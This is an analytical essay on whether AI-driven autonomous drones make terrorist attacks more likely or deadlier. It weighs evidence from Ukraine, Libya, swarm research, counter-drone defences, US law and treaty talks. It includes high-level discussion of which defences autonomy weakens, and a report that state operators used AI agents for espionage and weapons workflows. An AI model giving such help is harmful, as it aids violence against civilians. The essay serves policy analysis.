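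In most accounts from 2026, people still control the drones. In June, AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) described drones as "still mostly flown by pilots", and Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. In September, McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. According to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has said that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

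There are probably exceptions already. Walrus said both sides were capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely. Martyshchenko, reporting for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quotes an enthusiastic user who says the AI spots a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it before a person has noticed anything. The user is describing software that points out targets to an operator, although the article's headline refers to strikes "without an operator".

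Ukraine has shown that terminal guidance works at scale, but a person still has to choose each target. Russell's argument depends on drones that choose their own targets, which Ukraine has not shown to work at scale.

### What Operation Spiderweb owed to software

People who warn about terrorists using AI drones most often cite Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025. Cheap drones launched from inside Russia damaged or destroyed strategic bombers. Software helped a little by finishing some of the approaches. But Zelenskyy said Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own operator, which is the same ratio of pilots to drones as in any other piloted attack.

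Zelenskyy also said the preparation took more than a year and a half. Ukraine's security service ran it, with a state's money and munitions, trained pilots, and people who could work undercover in an enemy country for months. The AI probably increased the damage somewhat, but the raid would not have happened without the security service.

The targets also suited the software unusually well, because bombers are large, stand still, and look much like their photographs. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia later repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they would no longer match the images stored on a drone.

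A terrorist group could copy the idea on a smaller scale, which is a reasonable worry. But the operation relied mainly on smuggling and secrecy, and the group would need AI for very little of it.

### Whether any armed group has used an autonomous weapon

The closest thing to a documented case of drones attacking autonomously comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described fighting from the year before, in which forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down the troops' convoys, and that the systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

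The panel described what the weapon could do, but it did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack. Newspapers took its account to mean that a robot had killed people autonomously for the first time. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Zachary Kallenborn, who had earlier classed some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, thought autonomous use quite possible but unproven.

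The dispute over whether a person or a program picked the target may never be settled, because a video of the strike would look the same either way. It also has less to do with terrorism than its fame suggests, because the side that had the Kargu-2 was fighting for a recognised government with Turkey's support.

Later in 2021 the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre published *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a survey of how terrorists might misuse AI. They found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI directly, but warned that this could change as the technology became cheaper and easier to use. Five years later Broekaert and Clarke found much the same about Islamic State. Nobody has publicly shown that a non-state group carried out an attack with a weapon that selected its own targets. Such an attack would be hard to verify, so one may have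 happened without anyone outside the group knowing, but one that killed dozens of people would have drawn investigators.

### Swarms and weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn argues for treating armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction based on what they could do once somebody had them. He was writing mainly for military planners, and a state might well be able to build what he described. CSIS found that by about the end of 2024 Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost anyone, had only run small-scale experiments with true swarms.

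He has also studied swarms as carriers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Swarming Destruction* (2018), he and Philipp Bleek argued that swarms could make some of these weapons more effective, but could also help defenders detect them and respond. The main obstacle for a terrorist group is usually making or stealing the agent, and nearly every group that has tried has failed. An autonomous drone doesn't help with this, so CBRN swarms should worry us mostly in connection with states, or with groups that a state might arm.

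Kallenborn was more guarded about terrorists in the article he wrote with Gary Ackerman and Bleek. Software that flew the drones would remove one of their objections, the difficulty of coordinating many pilots. Their point about the truck bomb would still hold unless the drones became both easier to obtain than the bomb and about as deadly.

### Choussat's argument about indiscriminate killing

In July 2026 Choussat argued that Ukraine, the source of the evidence so far, is the wrong measure of what autonomy can do. An autonomous weapon on a battlefield has to tell its own side from the enemy, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Armies keep their pilots because people still do these things better. Someone who wants to kill civilians at random doesn't need to do any of this. On this view, the failures that Ukrainian officers complain about are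 failures at a harder task, so they offer little reassurance about terrorist attacks.

Choussat adds that drones can already find their way around buildings and follow people, and that these abilities are expensive mainly because users want the drone to return and to operate carefully. He concludes that the remaining barrier is integrating the existing pieces into one small, cheap machine. He thinks ethics and the military's other priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

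Selecting targets is much easier for a program that only has to recognise a human being than for one that has to recognise a Russian, so forecasts that rely on the difficulty of telling friend from foe should not be applied to terrorists.

Critics who responded to the essay online focused on the integration, which they considered a hard engineering problem that a group could solve only by trial and error. Terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers, and repeated tests are difficult to hide from intelligence services that are already watching. The critics made a partial exception for groups such as Hezbollah, which have workshops and a state supplier, but noted that these groups' enemies watch them closely and would retaliate.

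Ukrainian experience supports the critics. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that the full control system would be the biggest challenge. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones for Ukraine that navigate by matching the terrain below, called that ability one piece among "35 other things that need to work well". Most of those other things have nothing to do with telling soldiers apart, and an indiscriminate attacker would also need many of them. Such an attacker could tolerate a far higher failure rate than an army, so the task would be easier than Streem's, but still not easy.

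Choussat answers that terrorists need not do the engineering themselves. He expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first, and weaker states to want them as a deterrent. Terrorists might then get them by smuggling or from a sponsor. This is plausible, since armed groups have acquired most of their better drones that way. But it makes his warning depend on what governments build and whom they supply, which is close to the assumption about leaking arsenals that Paul Scharre criticized in 2017. It also applies much more to state-backed groups than to small independent cells. Choussat allows for 5, 10 or 15 years before cheap swarms of killer drones are available to everyone, so he and his critics could both be right about the next few years.

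### Chatbots as a source of know-how

AI might also help a group that lacks engineers by giving advice or writing the software. Islamic State's supporters have discussed this, without any known result. States have gone further. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Those operators had a state behind them, so their success would not show that a novice could do the same. Still, the models are improving quickly, and software is where they can help most. They cannot supply explosives or a private place to test, and a plotter who uses a commercial chatbot gives its maker a chance to notice. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all reported during 2026 that they had found state-sponsored hackers misusing their models.

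## Whether defences, policing and weapons law can stop such attacks

Most of the protection against a drone attack comes before launch. Police may hear of the plot, and controls on explosives may prevent the plotters from arming the drone. Once it is flying, defenders have to detect it, work out whether it is hostile, and stop it. If they fail, only walls, roofs and nets can protect the people it is meant to hit. Autonomy weakens some of these protections and has no effect on others.

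| Stage | What it involves | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on plots | Informants, tip-offs, surveillance of suspects | Small: fewer pilots to recruit, but perhaps more engineers |
| Control of explosives | Limits on sales, reports of suspicious purchases | None |
| Detection | Radar, cameras, microphones, radio receivers | Weakens radio receivers only |
| Identification | Telling hostile drones from harmless ones, finding the pilot | Harder, since there may be no pilot to find |
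| Interception | Jamming, taking over the controls, nets, gunfire | Weakens jamming and takeover only |
| Physical barriers | Walls, roofs, fixed netting | None |

AI mostly weakens defences that rely on radio, which suit cities best. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, a commentary on the 2026 World Cup, points out that anything fired at a drone over a full stadium may drop debris on the crowd. Security teams there would much rather land the drone safely or catch it in a net. Fibre-optic drones also defeat radio defences, so AI is only one reason these defences are becoming less effective.

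Defenders can shoot down a drone that has no pilot. *The Drone Threat to America's Cities* (Stodder, 2026) reports that Ukraine stops 95 percent of the Shaheds that Russia launches, and those mostly fly preset routes. But Ukraine uses military interceptors and experienced crews, and a Shahed is much larger than a quadcopter. Cities near the front also use barriers. Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank, reports in its *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026) that Kharkiv has put netting around many of its public areas. Few cities at peace would accept so much netting.

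Stopping plots at their earliest stages has worked best against small groups. On 16 June 2026 American prosecutors unsealed charges against five men accused of plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. These are allegations, but as in the earlier plots by lone attackers, the police intervened before an attack. Early detection offers less protection against a state-backed group, which can get its munitions from a government and prepare in a country where the police leave it alone.

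### Gatwick and the problem of identification

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. The airport stopped all flights, and new reports kept arriving as it tried to reopen. The shutdown lasted about 33 hours and disrupted around 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers.

Sussex Police collected 129 reports of drones and considered 109 credible. They never found a drone or a pilot, and no verified photograph emerged. A senior detective said there might not have been a drone, and the force then disowned his remark. The chief constable was certain there had been one, but he admitted that some witnesses might have seen the drones his officers were flying. The police arrested a local couple, released them without charge, and later paid them £200,000 in compensation.

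Staying open risked a collision with an airliner, but closing the airport for a false alarm would waste a great deal of money. EasyJet alone put its losses from the shutdown at £15 million. If someone did cause the shutdown, they didn't need explosives or AI to do it.

Afterwards, in March 2019, the British government widened the restricted zone around airports from one kilometre to about five. Gatwick and Heathrow bought anti-drone systems so that controllers would depend less on eyewitnesses. Most owners have had to register their drones since November 2019, and a 2021 law lets the police, in some circumstances, search people for drones and order pilots to land them. These measures deal well with careless pilots and with doubt about whether a drone is there, but they would not deter someone who had already decided to commit murder.

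Better detection also does not reveal intent. DRONELIFE (2026), a trade publication, notes that security staff cannot tell what an operator intends once a drone is in protected airspace. Nearly all of these operators are harmless. Micheal Torphy of the FBI told police chiefs that about 99.5 percent of the operators his colleagues encounter are "careless and clueless", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), an essay on a September 2026 PERF report.

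Even accurate detection systems are hard to use when attacks are rare. New York's police counted about 23,000 illegal flights a month in the summer of 2025. If a system mistook only 1 in 100 harmless flights for an attack, it would produce about 230 false alarms a month and very likely no true ones. Police would be clearing parks and stadiums every day if they acted on every alarm, but they might miss a real attack if they learned to ignore them. The Center for Internet Security's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* reports that real systems have high rates of false positives in dense cities.

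### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Until December 2025, an American police officer who brought down a drone could be breaking federal law, because the law treats a drone as an aircraft and protects its radio signals. Only a few federal agencies were exempt. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues had asked these agencies for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

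In an exercise in North Dakota in October 2025, several agencies spent three hours working through an imaginary attack in which armed drones killed people leaving a sports event. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* summarises the findings, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law published that December. Local officials had no record of what normally flies in their airspace, so they could not easily tell which sightings mattered. They were unsure which kinds of detection the law allowed, and they lacked money and the authority to intervene. Because the organisers wrote the deaths into the scenario, the exercise is evidence of confusion among the defenders but not of how likely such an attack is.

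Congress addressed part of this problem the day after the findings came out, when it passed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025. The Act lets trained state and local officers stop drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains the rules. Officers who only detect and track drones take an online course, while those who will seize or disable them attend a two-week course at an FBI school in Alabama. Before acting, they must judge the threat credible, and their response must be proportionate to it. Private contractors cannot qualify.

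The interim rule that put all this into effect came only in July 2026. By 1 July the school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, and a country with thousands of police forces will need many more. The federal agencies' own powers will lapse in September 2031 unless Congress renews them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* notes.

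### The 2026 World Cup

The rule took effect midway through the football World Cup, which brought 78 matches to 11 American cities. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) reports that the authorities imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions and seized more than 700 drones. According to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026), the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal flights by 15 July, and its director reported no major security incident. PERF later wrote that it knew of no report that anyone had turned one of the seized drones into a weapon.

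The officials who ran the World Cup operation called it a great success, and the police did find many of the hundreds of people who flew drones where they shouldn't have, without stopping the matches. A clumsy attacker might well have been caught the same way. But CSIS observed during the tournament that the command arrangements had so far faced only hobbyists, and no serious attacker appeared later. The World Cup therefore provides very little evidence of how these defences would perform against a prepared group, and even less of how they would perform against autonomous drones.

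### What officials have warned

American officials have expected a drone attack for years. In October 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that the bureau expected a drone attack in the United States on a vulnerable target such as a mass gathering. He cited how easy drones were to buy and fly, and their use overseas. In 2019 the New York police's counterterrorism chief, John Miller, told a meeting of the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that drones kept him up at night. PERF's 2020 report on police drones rated the danger of an attack as high, according to HSToday.

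The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In March the FBI told police in California that Iran might be planning a drone attack there. The intelligence was unverified, and nobody found evidence of a plot. Stodder, who once oversaw counter-drone policy at the Department of Homeland Security, accepts this but thinks the wider danger is growing. Much of his concern is about panic, which he compares with the fear around Washington in October 2002, when two snipers killed ten people over three weeks. A similar drone attack could paralyse a city without causing mass casualties.

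In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared*, written for the anniversary in September, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman called drones the most pressing threat from terrorists and other hostile actors. He also wrote that Congress had yet to pass legislation strengthening the government's powers against drones, which seems to conflict with the SAFER SKIES Act unless he meant a further bill. His broader complaint that the country is unprepared is easier to defend, given how few officers had finished the training.

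PERF published *A Clear and Present Danger* in the same month, drawing on a meeting of about 150 police chiefs, officials and industry representatives and on answers from 269 police agencies. In the report, Wexler warned that the lack of an attack so far does not prove there is no threat. SmarterArticles found surprisingly little about AI in the report. Wexler mentions that some drones in Ukraine now need little or no signal, but the report's figures cover ordinary drones with human pilots.

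European planning also starts from ordinary drones. Britain's counter-drone strategy of October 2019 listed terrorist attacks, especially with modified drones, among the main harms to prevent, along with smuggling into prisons and disruption of infrastructure. The European Commission has since published an action plan that covers prevention, detection and response, and supports common tests for counter-drone equipment. Christopher Church, a forensics specialist quoted in INTERPOL's *Defending against drones in the air and at sea*, says that development of such equipment had until then been "ad hoc". In December 2025, Europol's Innovation Lab set out scenarios for 2035 in which criminals and terrorists use unmanned machines. It presented them as possibilities to prepare for, not as a forecast that autonomous attacks will begin by then.

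### Whether the warnings overstate the danger

Sceptics have good reason to distrust the numbers in these warnings. New York bans almost all drone take-offs without a permit, so its 23,000 flights a month mostly measure how many people ignore the ban. The National Football League logged about a dozen drone incursions in 2017 and 2,845 in 2023, but its stadiums have had to run detection equipment since 2021, which would raise the count even if the number of drones had not changed. Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, cites 601 sightings near American airports between April and June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter, as evidence of a national security crisis. But more people fly drones in spring than in winter, and some sightings may not be of drones. His most alarming example is an airline pilot's report of a possible collision near New York, but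 inspectors found no evidence that anything had hit the aircraft.

Some of those giving the warnings have a stake in them. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supports the series in which PERF's report appeared. That does not make the report wrong, and PERF's candour about the World Cup drones makes it more credible.

Wexler replies that the quiet so far proves little, and that the United States suffered for a failure of imagination in 2001. He is right that a rare attack can follow a long quiet period, but the quiet is still evidence. How much it counts against a warning depends on how strong the warning was. PERF acknowledges in its report that the country has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 1 in 3 since Wray's testimony, the chance of eight years without one would have been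 about 4 percent. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 20, the chance of eight quiet years would have been about 66 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that an attack was imminent in 2018, but hardly any evidence against the view that one would happen eventually. The yearly chance may also have risen as drones improved.

Even a low chance of an attack can justify spending on detection and training, particularly since both also help with smugglers and careless pilots. But treating every light in the sky as an attack is an overreaction, and it proved very expensive at Gatwick. The threat from piloted drones is reason enough to prepare, even without AI, and the official warnings add little support for the claim that AI will make attacks much deadlier.

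### Whether a treaty would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists

Campaigners for a treaty want to intervene much earlier, by stopping armies from building autonomous weapons in large numbers. In an open letter in July 2015, Stuart Russell and many other AI researchers argued that if one major power developed such weapons, others would follow. They wrote that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists would buy them on the black market. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In December 2023, 152 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution that listed the spread of these weapons to non-state groups as a concern.

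Paul Scharre objects that the parts for a crude autonomous weapon are already on general sale, and the history of landmines gives his objection some support. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines persuaded most countries to stop making them, but Islamic State made its own in Iraq and Syria. A treaty on autonomy would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chemical stockpiles, but a software update may be the only difference between a drone that follows a target someone has chosen and one that chooses its own.

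How much a treaty would help depends on how hard these weapons are to build. If amateurs can assemble them from hobby parts, Scharre's objection is close to decisive. If the engineering is as difficult as Choussat's critics say, terrorists would have to get the weapons from a state, and limiting state production would help a good deal. People who doubt that amateurs can build slaughterbots therefore have the best reason to want a treaty. A treaty would still do nothing about piloted drones, or about governments that arm militias and decline to sign.

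No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, so whether one would help stop such attacks is untested. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

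The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Governments will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The rules they propose could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Supporters of a ban, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

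Governments could still negotiate a treaty in another forum without the countries that object, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would discourage the countries that joined from building or selling autonomous weapons. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, which would leave their arsenals uncovered.
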